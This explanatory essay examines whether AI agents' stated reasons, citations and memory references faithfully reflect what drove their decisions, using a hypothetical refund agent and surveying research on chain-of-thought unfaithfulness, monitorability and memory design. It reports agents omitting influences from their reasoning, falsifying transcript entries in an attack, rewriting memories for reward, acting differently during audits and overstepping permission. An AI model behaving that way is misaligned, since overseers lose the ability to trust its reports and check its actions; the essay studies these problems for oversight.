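Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often report a cause that seems likely instead of observing the real one. These reports are right when the likely cause is also the real one. The experiments can't show how language models work, but the detergent study resembles the refund case. The words in the students' memory affected their choice, but the students sincerely gave another reason.

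A citation can also go wrong when a model produces a statement from what it learned in training and then attaches a document that happens to support it, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out. The refund agent could do the same with a memory entry. Anyone who looked up the entry would find a goodwill refund and accept the explanation.

### Does the reason mention what mattered?

The most direct test alters one factor and checks whether the agent's stated reason cites that factor when it changes the agent's behaviour. For the refund agent, the factor is the memory it received. The shop collects past decisions, each with the reason the agent gave. It replays every decision many times with the original memory and with neutral text in its place, and marks the decisions where the agent's actions differ by more than chance would explain. Someone who hasn't seen these results then marks the explanations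 that give the memory as a reason for the decision. "Past refunds were well rated, but this case is different" doesn't count, because the agent mentions the memory only as something it set aside.

Suppose the shop tests 100 decisions and gets these invented results:

| | Memory mattered | Memory made no difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent named memory | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Agent did not name memory | 38 | 22 | 60 |
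| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Memory affected 70 of the agent's decisions, and the agent named it as a reason in 32 of them (46%). The agent named memory 40 times in all, so 80% of those mentions were correct.

Memory mattered in 70% of the decisions, so an agent that named it in 40 decisions at random would be right about 70% of the time, not far below the 80% observed. A better comparison is how often the agent named memory when it mattered (46%) and when it didn't (27%). The difference of 19 points has an approximate 95% interval from −1 to 39, so with only 100 decisions, the shop can't quite rule out that the agent's mentions are unrelated to memory's influence.

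If the agent doesn't mention memory, the manager learns little about whether memory mattered. It mattered in 38 of the 60 decisions (63%) where the agent didn't mention it, close to the overall rate of 70%.

### Can a reader predict the agent from its explanation?

A good explanation should help someone predict what the agent will do in other cases. To test this, the shop writes changed cases before it runs any of them. In one, the past refunds have one-point ratings, and in another, the customer's parcel is due tomorrow. One reader predicts what the agent will do in each case using its explanation, and a second reader predicts without the explanation. The shop then runs the agent on the cases and compares what it does with both readers' predictions.

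If the agent said it issued the refund because customers had rated refunds highly, the first reader will expect fewer refunds after one-point ratings. Suppose this reader predicts 16 of 20 cases correctly and the second reader predicts 13. The explanation then seems to have added three correct predictions. The second reader is essential because a person, or a language model in the reader's place, can predict a lot from common sense. The shop also needs more than one reader of each kind, since some people are better at predicting.

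Vague explanations do badly on this test. "I wanted to help the customer" fits a refund and a tracking update equally well, so it doesn't help predict which one the agent will choose. An explanation can also be accurate but narrow, and help predict only the few cases it mentions.

Davies and Bearman cite a study of 18 frontier models by Mayne and colleagues, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness: LLM Self-Explanations Help Predict Model Behavior*. Its main finding, given in the title, is that a model's explanations help predict its behaviour. Explanations can therefore be useful on average even if they often omit something that influenced the behaviour.

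### Does the action follow the written reasoning?

If the agent writes its reasoning before acting, a third test is to edit that reasoning and let the agent continue. The shop keeps the context as recorded, including the two refund entries, but changes "Earlier customers liked their goodwill refunds, so I'll issue one" to "Earlier customers disliked their goodwill refunds, so I'll check the tracking first." Suppose the agent issued a refund in 46 of 50 runs with its original reasoning. If it still issues one in 44 of 50 runs after the edit, the written argument had little effect on the decision. If the number falls to 5, the agent acts on what it has written.

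Cutting the agent's reasoning short shows whether the agent needed the rest. Rewording it without changing its meaning shows whether the exact wording mattered, which would suggest that the wording carried information a reader can't see. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues shortened and reworded the reasoning of Claude models and inserted mistakes into it. The models' answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

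An agent can pass this test and still give an incomplete reason. If the memory entries led it to write "A goodwill refund is appropriate here", and that sentence led to the refund, editing the sentence will change the action even though the sentence doesn't mention memory. An agent can also fail the test for a harmless reason, because the model may notice that the edited text contradicts the entries and correct the text. The shop can't run the test if the provider doesn't show the reasoning or doesn't let customers replace it.

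### From simple hints to passing details

The best-known experiments of the first kind use multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified the choice on other grounds in their written reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to exam questions, such as an answer suggested by the user or included in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

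In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Of the six types of hint, consistency hints had the lowest rate, at 35.5%. In Anthropic's design, these hints present an answer as one the model gave earlier, which makes them the closest of the six to a memory of past behaviour.

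The exact rates depend on how researchers recognise an acknowledgement. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Where the manager looks for the reason also matters. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that answers are much shorter than the reasoning behind them and omit most of it. Either way, someone who reads only the agent's message to the customer will miss many of the influences found in the reasoning.

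Models may also report some influences more readily than others. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same pattern holds for memories, agents will rarely acknowledge the ones that helped them.

Real memories are less conspicuous than a hint that gives away the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested seven models, mostly from 2025, with irrelevant details that a user mentions in passing. In one case, a user booking a flight remarks that one of the airlines has been criticised for its labour practices. They recorded what the model chose without the remark, then added the remark and checked whether the choice changed. GPT-5 read the model's reasoning and judged whether the detail had played a role.

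| Task | Changed decisions where the judge found the detail's influence |
|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 16% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 57% |
| Choice of a software library | 93% |

The judge was told which detail to look for, so an auditor without that information would probably find less. It agreed with human readers in 88.3% of 120 cases. It saw only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, which may have lowered those models' rates.

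An ordinary instruction in the system prompt to focus on practical matters such as price and timing made the reasoning even less informative. The models changed their everyday choices almost as often as before, but the judge found the influence in their reasoning in only 5% of cases. Similarly, if the shop told its agent to base refunds on company policy alone, the agent might keep issuing the same refunds and cite the policy as its reason.

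Most of the evidence on the newest models comes from their developers. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less faithful in some situations than that of a previous-generation model. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its own models, though less in the more powerful ones. No leading developer publishes results for all three ways reasoning can mislead. Developers also use different tests, so their figures don't show whose models give the most faithful reasons.

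### Citations that fit but did not produce the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers with the help of documents found by a search. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced the statement. If a model answers from its training alone that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then attaches a document that confirms it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

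One experiment tested whether a model cites a document for its content or only because the document contains a phrase from the answer. The model first answered a question from five documents. A short phrase from its answer was then added to another document, where it made no sense, and the model was asked the question again. A model that cites a document for its content should ignore the stray phrase. Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers, cited the altered document in 57% of cases when the search had returned it but the model had not cited it before, in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and in 12% when it was a random document.

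*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller model and added a control without the planted phrase. The control shows that a figure like the 55% is hard to interpret, because when the model already cites a document, it will usually cite it again without the phrase. Among documents the model had not cited before, the planted phrase led it to cite 9% to 15% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages.

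In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article was still available.

They also tested three agents trained from the same model by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more.

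Khan and Bhuyan describe about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful, but their test counts the citations that moved because of four words in an altered document, which isn't quite the same thing. A citation that didn't move may also be post-rationalised, and one that moved may have been faithful before the alteration. As Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the altered document does contain the words of the answer, so a model that cites it could also be following its instruction to answer from the documents.

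The shop could add "issued a goodwill refund" to an entry about a changed delivery address and see whether the agent starts citing that entry. If it does, the agent is citing entries that share words with its explanation, and the shop can't rely on those citations to find the cause of the refund. The shop still needs a replay to test whether a cited entry affected the refund.

### Can a model observe its own states?

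A model's account of itself would deserve more trust if the model had some access to its own internal states. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's answers from examples of its behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second model did, so it seems to have used information that wasn't in the behaviour the second model was trained on. This result held for simple tasks but not for more complex ones.

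Jack Lindsey tested Claude models more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's internal activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the most favourable settings.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, it more often claimed the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state, but Lindsey could get a false explanation by manipulating that state.

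Neither study asked a model whether a particular memory had influenced a decision. Together, the studies make it plausible that an agent's account sometimes contains information that an outsider lacks. But the detection rate was 20% at best, so the manager can't rely on the agent's account without checking it.

### When the task needs the reasoning

Written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that this is especially likely on hard tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a reader can see part of the work.

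METR supported this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which repeated Anthropic's experiment with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. When a model used such a hint, its reasoning almost always showed that it had. METR also found that when the reasoning didn't state that the model had used a hint, it often contained enough traces of the hint for a judge to detect its use.

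Duzan and Stickland found a smaller benefit. They replaced the remark about the airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. One company operates the airline under licence, a second does the ground handling for that company, and the second company has withheld overtime pay. The model has to combine these facts to connect the airline with the offence. On everyday choices, the share of influences that the judge could find rose from 12% to 51%, but almost half remained hidden even though the model had needed several steps to act on them.

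The chain length that forced a model to reason in writing also varied by model. Six links were enough for most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed 15. As models become able to do more without writing, fewer tasks will require written reasoning. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra and saying that the set of tasks the model can complete without written reasoning "is greatly expanded". Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still describes the reasoning as legible and informative.

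For difficult work, the 2026 evidence still supports reading an agent's reasoning. OpenAI says its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running, though nobody can now test this. Handling a refund is much easier than breaking into a company. An agent that has just read two refund entries can copy the pattern without mentioning them, so the shop can take little assurance from the argument from necessity. If the agent had to combine a delivery date, a courier's notice and the terms of an earlier settlement, its reasoning would be more likely to show which of these it had used.

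### Testing the explanation before anyone reads it

Two recent systems run such tests as part of writing an explanation. In both, a language model explains the behaviour of a separate program, so they don't address a model's knowledge of itself. But they show what happens to an explanation when software has to check it first.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents FAX, a system for explainable AI (XAI), the study of methods for explaining what models do. A language model drafts an explanation of a program's behaviour and divides it into separate claims. For each claim that lacks solid evidence, it plans up to three tests on the program. Suppose the draft says that a game-playing program made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX removes the iron from the game and runs the program again. If the program still makes the pickaxe, FAX removes or rewrites the claim.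 It keeps claims that pass, and either omits unresolved ones or marks them as uncertain.

The researchers tested FAX on three programs that had learned different habits in Crafter, a game about gathering resources and surviving. One looked for diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided fighting. Qwen3-32B, the language model that FAX used, also evaluated the explanations. It read each explanation, proposed five changes to the game, and predicted what the program would do after each change. The faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions.

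| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Output of standard explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Draft by a language model with those tools | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Draft, then general reflection on it | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Draft, then tests of its claims (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.90 |

The grading model rated the untested draft as informative as the final FAX explanation, but the draft's predictions were right much less often. Asking the model that wrote the draft to reconsider it didn't help, which suggests that the improvement came from the tests rather than the rewriting.

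The score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the claims were true. The predictions depend on what each explanation says, so an explanation with simple claims may get easier questions. Kim and colleagues used models from a single family and did not test whether the explanations help people. With its checks, FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without them.

FAX had no such advantage on three familiar sets of data about diabetes, credit and reoffending. A language model with no access to the program scored 0.74, against 0.70 for FAX, because it could guess the program's decisions from general knowledge. When the researchers retrained each program without its most important input, the language model's score fell but FAX's did not. The reader who predicts refunds from common sense poses the same problem. However, general knowledge doesn't always distort the results.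 In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues asked models to explain why a program had crashed a simulated lunar lander. Hiding the name of the game did not make the explanations worse, though a language model judged their quality and nobody tested their faithfulness.

The other system, AXIS, explains why a simulated car did something. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) let a language model query a driving simulator for up to ten rounds. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, change how one behaves, or look up what one was doing. In one scenario, a car changes to the left lane after another car cuts in and slows down. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrote that the other car had moved ahead and created space. When it could query the simulator, it correctly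 explained that the car changed lanes to avoid slowing down.

The researchers tested five language models on ten scenarios. AXIS raised the correctness of the explanations by between 0.23 and 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Claude 3.5 scored correctness by comparing each explanation with one the researchers had written. Claude 3.5 also used each explanation to predict the car's destination and next action. AXIS improved the destination predictions for four of the five models, but it improved the next-action predictions for only two and made them worse for three.

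These gains may be overstated. AXIS produced a new explanation in each round, and the reported scores use the best one, while the comparison method had only one attempt. Most of the changes in prediction accuracy are also small enough to be due to chance.

AXIS did worse when a driver behaved irrationally or a building hid a vehicle. The language models treated every driver as rational, so they never ran a simulation in which one wasn't. A system like this can reject false claims but will miss any cause it doesn't test.

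The shop could apply the same method by having the software replay the refund decision before showing the manager the agent's explanation. If the agent says that good ratings led to the refund, the software would lower the ratings, repeat the decision 50 times, and remove the claim if the refund rate stayed the same. It should also test some causes the agent did not mention, such as the customer's wording and the system prompt. Otherwise the manager could miss that a sentence in the shop's system prompt mattered more than the ratings.

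## Designing agents whose records are their reasons

A designer can try to build an agent in which the record of a decision also produces the decision, instead of using replays and prediction tests to check an explanation after it is written. Medical advice software of the 1970s came close to this design.

### Rules that a program both runs and reads out

MYCIN, a Stanford University program, advised physicians on bacterial infections. Its knowledge was mainly rules from experts. One rule was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and round, there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*.

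*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, revised from a 1977 paper) describes how MYCIN answered questions about its reasoning. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, to the facts that its rules required. If it asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital and the physician typed WHY, MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply, with the conditions it had already established and the one it still had to check. A second WHY displayed the next goal, identifying the organism. Typing HOW led back to the evidence. When a physician asked how MYCIN had obtained the result of the staining test, it replied that the physician had given it in answer to question 11.

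To answer such questions, MYCIN kept a tree of its goals during the consultation, recording which rules it had tried for each goal, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why. The rules used 60 basic functions with English templates, so software could translate any rule into English directly from the code. The physician therefore read the same rule that the program had run.

These explanations had gaps, which appeared when Clancey used MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. He analyses the gaps in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article. One rule stopped MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule includes neither fact. MYCIN could explain that it had rejected tetracycline because the patient was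 six, but not why the patient's age mattered. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they followed, many also could not, or answered slowly and tentatively.

MYCIN's explanations also left out one cause of its behaviour, which was that it tried the rules for a goal in the order the developers had entered them. It would ask about alcoholism before steroids, for example, because rule 535 comes before rule 543. There was no medical reason for this order, and MYCIN could not report the actual reason.

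Clancey had thought of a justification as objective proof that a rule was correct. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he called it a design rationale instead, because people can construct any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change. A useful rationale records what was wrong with the previous version in practice. For the shop, "We added this rule because customers with broken goods were waiting two weeks for a decision" would be more useful than "Refunds make customers happy", because a later manager could use it to judge when the rule is no longer needed.

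### A simulated pilot that repeats its decisions

A list of applied rules can also be too long to help. A simulated fighter pilot in Johnson's *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994) applied more than 6,000 rules in a typical run. Johnson's explanation system, Debrief, recorded the situation at each important decision instead of every rule the pilot applied.

When a user asks why the pilot started using its weapons, Debrief restores the saved situation and disconnects the pilot's decision program from the flight simulator. It runs the program once to confirm that the pilot makes the same choice. Then it removes features of the situation one by one and runs the program again each time. If the pilot chooses something else, the missing feature mattered. Debrief needed seven tests to explain the weapons decision. Two established that the other aircraft mattered, and five identified the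 relevant facts about it, such as that it was known to be hostile. Debrief also reported that in a slightly different situation the pilot might have flown closer to the other aircraft.

This is an early form of replay, under very favourable conditions. The saved situation was a list of separate features, the original decision program was still available, and nothing in the test could affect the outside world. Still, Debrief could miss that a decision depended on something being absent, unless the programmers had stored the absence explicitly, for example as "unknown". It also had to detect when the pilot inferred a removed feature again from the rest of the situation. Similarly, a language-model agent can search its memory again and find the entry an investigator has just deleted. Because Debrief removed one feature at a time, it would probably have missed two features that were each enough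 to produce the decision.

Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief during its development and found the explanations very helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. They often also wanted to question the beliefs behind a decision, so Johnson added a way to do that.

### What changes when a language model reads the record

A rule in MYCIN could contribute to a conclusion only if the program ran it, and running it left a record in the tree of goals. Using a memory entry is not a separate step that can be logged, because the model reads the entry together with everything else in the context. A log can show that the refund entries were in the context, but not whether the agent used them. The agent can issue a refund without using them, or it can misread them, as Zhao and colleagues found agents often do with summaries.

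One way to restore part of MYCIN's guarantee is to store experience as executable code instead of only as text, as *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does. If the shop's agent saved "refund if the parcel arrived broken" as a function, the log could show that the function ran and returned "refund". But if a model wrote the function and decided when to call it, both choices would still need an explanation.

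Another way is to keep the refund decision in the model and let ordinary code control whether it takes effect. The shop's refund tool could compare the problem labels itself and reject every call that doesn't name a stored case with the same problem. The two refund entries are about broken and wrong goods, so neither would permit a refund for a late parcel. The stored case would then be a condition of any refund that went through, much like a condition in one of MYCIN's rules. It would explain why the software allowed the refund, though not why the agent asked for one. The drawback is that the agent could never refund a new kind of problem by itself. The labels also have to be right, and a model that writes its own labels could mark a late parcel as broken.

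### Past successes offered as reasons

A third approach restricts what an explanation may contain without changing how the agent makes decisions. *HCI-EDM* (2026), a January preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents such a system for an agent that plans delivery routes. When the agent does something unexpected, or a person asks for an explanation, the software looks for a similar past episode that went well and cites it.

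The system may cite an episode only if it meets three thresholds: a similarity of at least 0.87 to the present situation, a planning efficiency of at least 0.8, and a score of at least 4 out of 5 for how completely its record can be inspected. (The preprint defines efficiency as the number of actions taken divided by the length of the best plan. That would reward wasted steps, so the ratio is presumably inverted.) The thresholds are fixed, so the system can't lower them to find something to cite.

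A language model then fills out a template in at most 85 words. It must copy all figures from the record, and the software rejects the text if any figure differs. When no episode qualifies, the system reports that there is no precedent and recommends human oversight instead of offering an explanation. This happened in 14 of the 120 simulated episodes in the test.

The comparison was with an agent that explained itself through ordinary written reasoning.

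| Measure | HCI-EDM | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 4.62 | 3.87 |
| Explanations that a reader could verify | 91% | 43% |
| Correlation between trust and the agent's success | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Time from explanation to trust rating | 20.7 seconds | 42.3 seconds |

The trust ratings and times came from proxy models, programs that stand in for human supervisors, and no people took part in the test. The proxies were designed to give higher trust ratings to explanations with quantitative evidence and lower ratings to speculation. HCI-EDM always supplies figures when it cites a precedent, so its higher trust score largely reflects the proxies' design. The share of verifiable explanations is more informative, because it depends on whether a reader can look up the cited episode and check the figures.

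But checking the episode doesn't establish that it influenced the agent. Both versions in the test used the same planner and memory, and differed only in how they explained the result. HCI-EDM searches for a precedent after something has triggered an explanation, so it may cite an episode that the planner never used. According to the preprint, the system does not try to explain the agent's intentions or internal reasoning. Yet one of its templates begins "Reusing proven strategy from Episode", which is a claim that the agent used the cited episode.

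In the shop, such a system might report that the refund for the late parcel followed the broken-parcel case, which earned five points. The manager could look up the case and confirm the rating. But if the shop had replaced its agent with a coin toss, and the coin had landed on "refund", the software could have found the same case and printed the same explanation.

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats faithfulness and auditability as separate goals. An explanation is auditable if someone can verify where its evidence came from. The survey proposes a standard bundle of records for each result, including a summary of the plan, the tool calls, and short codes that reveal whether anyone has altered the evidence. Such a bundle would make the broken-parcel case easier to audit, but the case might still have had no influence on the refund.

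A precedent can still help a supervisor who wants to know whether this kind of action has worked before. HCI-EDM is less suited to this than it appears, because its long-term memory discards episodes that score below the thresholds. If a strategy succeeded once and failed nine times, the supervisor may see only the success.

### Design choices compared

Several other design choices can tie a decision more closely to its records, or preserve the evidence that someone will need to examine it.

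| Design choice | What it provides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show the deciding step only the entries it will cite | No other memory entry can reach that step | The agent may lack a memory it needs |
| Repeat the decision from the cited entries alone | A measure of whether those entries are enough | Many extra model calls and a simulated order system |
| Keep the raw trace behind each summary | A way to check the summary against events | More storage and more personal data |
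| Keep every version of an entry unaltered | The exact text that existed at the time | Conflict with requests to delete data |

For the first choice, the shop splits the decision into two calls. The first call selects entries from memory, and the second receives only those entries, the system prompt and the customer's message. The explanation can then list every memory entry available to the second call, but it can't show which entries affected the decision or rule out the system prompt as the cause.

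The first call can also undermine the arrangement if a model selects the entries and already favours a refund. It may pass on the two refund entries and leave out a case where a tracking link solved the problem. The entries would then be a result of the choice as well as a cause of it. The shop can reduce this risk by using a fixed search rule instead of a model, and by recording every entry the first call read but did not pass on.

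### Repeating the refund from the cited entry

The second choice is to test a cited entry by itself. Suppose the agent received five memory entries, issued the refund, and cited the broken-parcel case as its reason. The software removes the other four entries, keeps the system prompt and the customer's message, and has the agent decide again. If the agent still issues refunds, the cited entry seems to be enough to explain them.

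That conclusion needs a control with no entries. A related method, Causal Memory Intervention, compares a model's behaviour with a memory, without it, and with an altered version of it. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses these comparisons to decide which memories a model should receive, but the shop can use the same comparisons to test an explanation. The table gives invented results for two agents that cite the same entry, with 50 runs in each condition.

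| Memory in the context | Refunds by agent A | Refunds by agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All five entries | 46 | 46 |
| Only the cited entry | 45 | 45 |
| The cited entry with a one-point rating | 13 | 45 |
| No entries | 11 | 44 |

Both agents almost always issue a refund when they have only the cited entry. For agent A, the entry raises the refund rate by 68 percentage points over the control, and most of that increase disappears when the rating is bad. These results support its explanation well, though the wrong-item entry might have been enough too. For agent B, the entry raises the rate by only 2 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −10 to 14. Agent B would very probably have issued the refund even with an empty memory.

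The control doesn't show what caused agent B's refund, because the system prompt and the customer's message are still in the context. Suppose the shop removes the sentence about customer satisfaction from the prompt and rewords the message as a neutral question about delivery. If agent B still issues a refund in 43 of 50 runs, the most likely explanation is a habit from training. No entry in the memory store records that habit, so the shop can accurately tell the manager only that the agent didn't need its memory to issue this refund. To stop such refunds, the shop would have to add an instruction about late parcels, restrict the refund tool or change the model.

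If the software ran this test before printing an explanation, it would cite an entry only when the agent issues a refund with that entry alone and much less often with no entries. HCI-EDM also withholds some explanations, but it does so when no similar success exists. At 50 runs per version, the table takes 200 runs per agent, so the shop would probably test only large refunds and a random sample of the rest.

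### Keeping the evidence intact

The other two choices preserve evidence so that someone can examine it later. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes TierMem, which saves the whole interaction history in immutable pages of about 1,000 tokens. Whenever it completes a page, it writes short summaries and links each one to the pages that support it. The agent normally searches the summaries because that is faster. In the shop, an auditor could follow the link from the summary "Customers rate refunds highly" and find that both customers had received broken or wrong goods.

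The agent could also follow the link. WikiTrace, the system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), connects every lesson to its source so that the agent can check whether the lesson suits the current task. That check might prevent the refund. But if the agent opens the source and still issues a refund, the log has to show that it opened the source, because the source may have influenced the agent more than the lesson did.

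The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that systems that condense their memories usually lose track of the sources. Keeping the raw records may also help the agent do its work. In one experiment in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that could keep, delete or merge their records of past episodes kept them by default, and did better than agents that had to merge them.

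*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists other facts about a memory that accountability requires: the circumstances of its retrieval, the period for which it is valid, any conflict with other memories, and its influence on what came later. Software can record the first three, at least in part, when it stores or retrieves the memory. Finding the memory's influence usually requires a replay.

The store keeps every version by adding a new entry for each correction and leaving the old one in place with its dates. This protects the evidence against later changes but doesn't make it true. If the agent once wrote down a guess that a customer was unhappy because it had not offered a refund, the store will preserve that guess even if it was wrong.

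Such a store also makes it hard to honour a customer's request to erase her data. *Always-On Agents* reports that the research it surveyed has not resolved this conflict. The shop could delete the text and keep only a short code computed from it. The code would prove that an entry had existed, and anyone with a copy of the text could confirm that it matched. But nobody without a copy could read what the agent had read or use it in a replay.

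### Who may change a memory

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, argues that researchers should address these questions while such memory is still at an early stage. Episodic memory is memory of particular events in which the agent took part, and both refund entries are examples. He proposes four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret the memories.
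2. Users should be able to add and delete them.
3. Their format should allow users to detach them from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit them.

The first principle is needed because people can't watch everything an agent does and have to rely on its memories to monitor it. Text and video are easy to interpret, but complete recordings may be too large to use. DeChant would accept compressed memories if people could get reliable summaries of them and ask questions such as "what was different this time?" The second principle lets users protect their privacy and influence what the agent does next, for example by adding a bad episode as a warning. The third follows from the second, since nobody can yet reliably remove information from a model's weights.

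DeChant gives two reasons for the fourth principle. An agent that can change its memories may corrupt the record, and it may have a motive to do so. If its reward depends on performance that it reports from memory, it could get more reward by rewriting the memory than by doing better work. Agents do sometimes tamper with records, as they did when they falsified entries in the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

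Many current agents don't follow this principle. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* describes agents' memory as editable text that the agents maintain themselves. DeChant accepts that the software has to shape a memory when creating it, but he wants the agent not to change it afterwards. Taken literally, his rule also stops an agent from adding lessons of its own. A less strict design would let the agent propose a lesson, which separate software would store beside the unchanged original as a new entry labelled as the agent's interpretation.

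DeChant also sees four risks in memory itself. An agent that remembers what it has done and what it has told people can maintain a more elaborate deception. It can retain private information, so that one member of a household could use a robot to spy on the others. It may learn when safety audits usually take place and behave differently during them. And its use of memories may be hard to predict. In his example, a household robot sees its owner borrow sugar from the flat next door. Later, when someone asks it to bake cookies, it enters the flat by itself, because it has not understood that the owner first asked permission. The refund agent may have made a similar mistake if it copied a refund for broken goods and missed the condition that justified it.

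The paper is an argument and a research agenda, and it reports no experiments. DeChant's evidence on deception is indirect and comes from a simulation in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad holds notes on the current task, so this result provides little evidence about memories of past events.

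DeChant writes that explaining why an agent acted requires an accurate history of what it did. He adds that the agent's memory should include some record of how internal states, such as goals, led to its actions. MYCIN's tree contained this information. The nearest equivalent in a language-model agent is its written reasoning, which can leave out an influence that changed the decision.

DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users delete memories and keeping those memories accurate. The person who deletes a memory may also be the one whose decisions it documents. If the manager deletes both refund entries after a complaint from the finance department, the agent can't use them again, but nobody can repeat the original decision either. The shop could remove the entries from the agent's store and keep a sealed copy for auditors. That would work for entries the shop no longer wants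 its agent to follow, but not for data a customer has asked the shop to erase.
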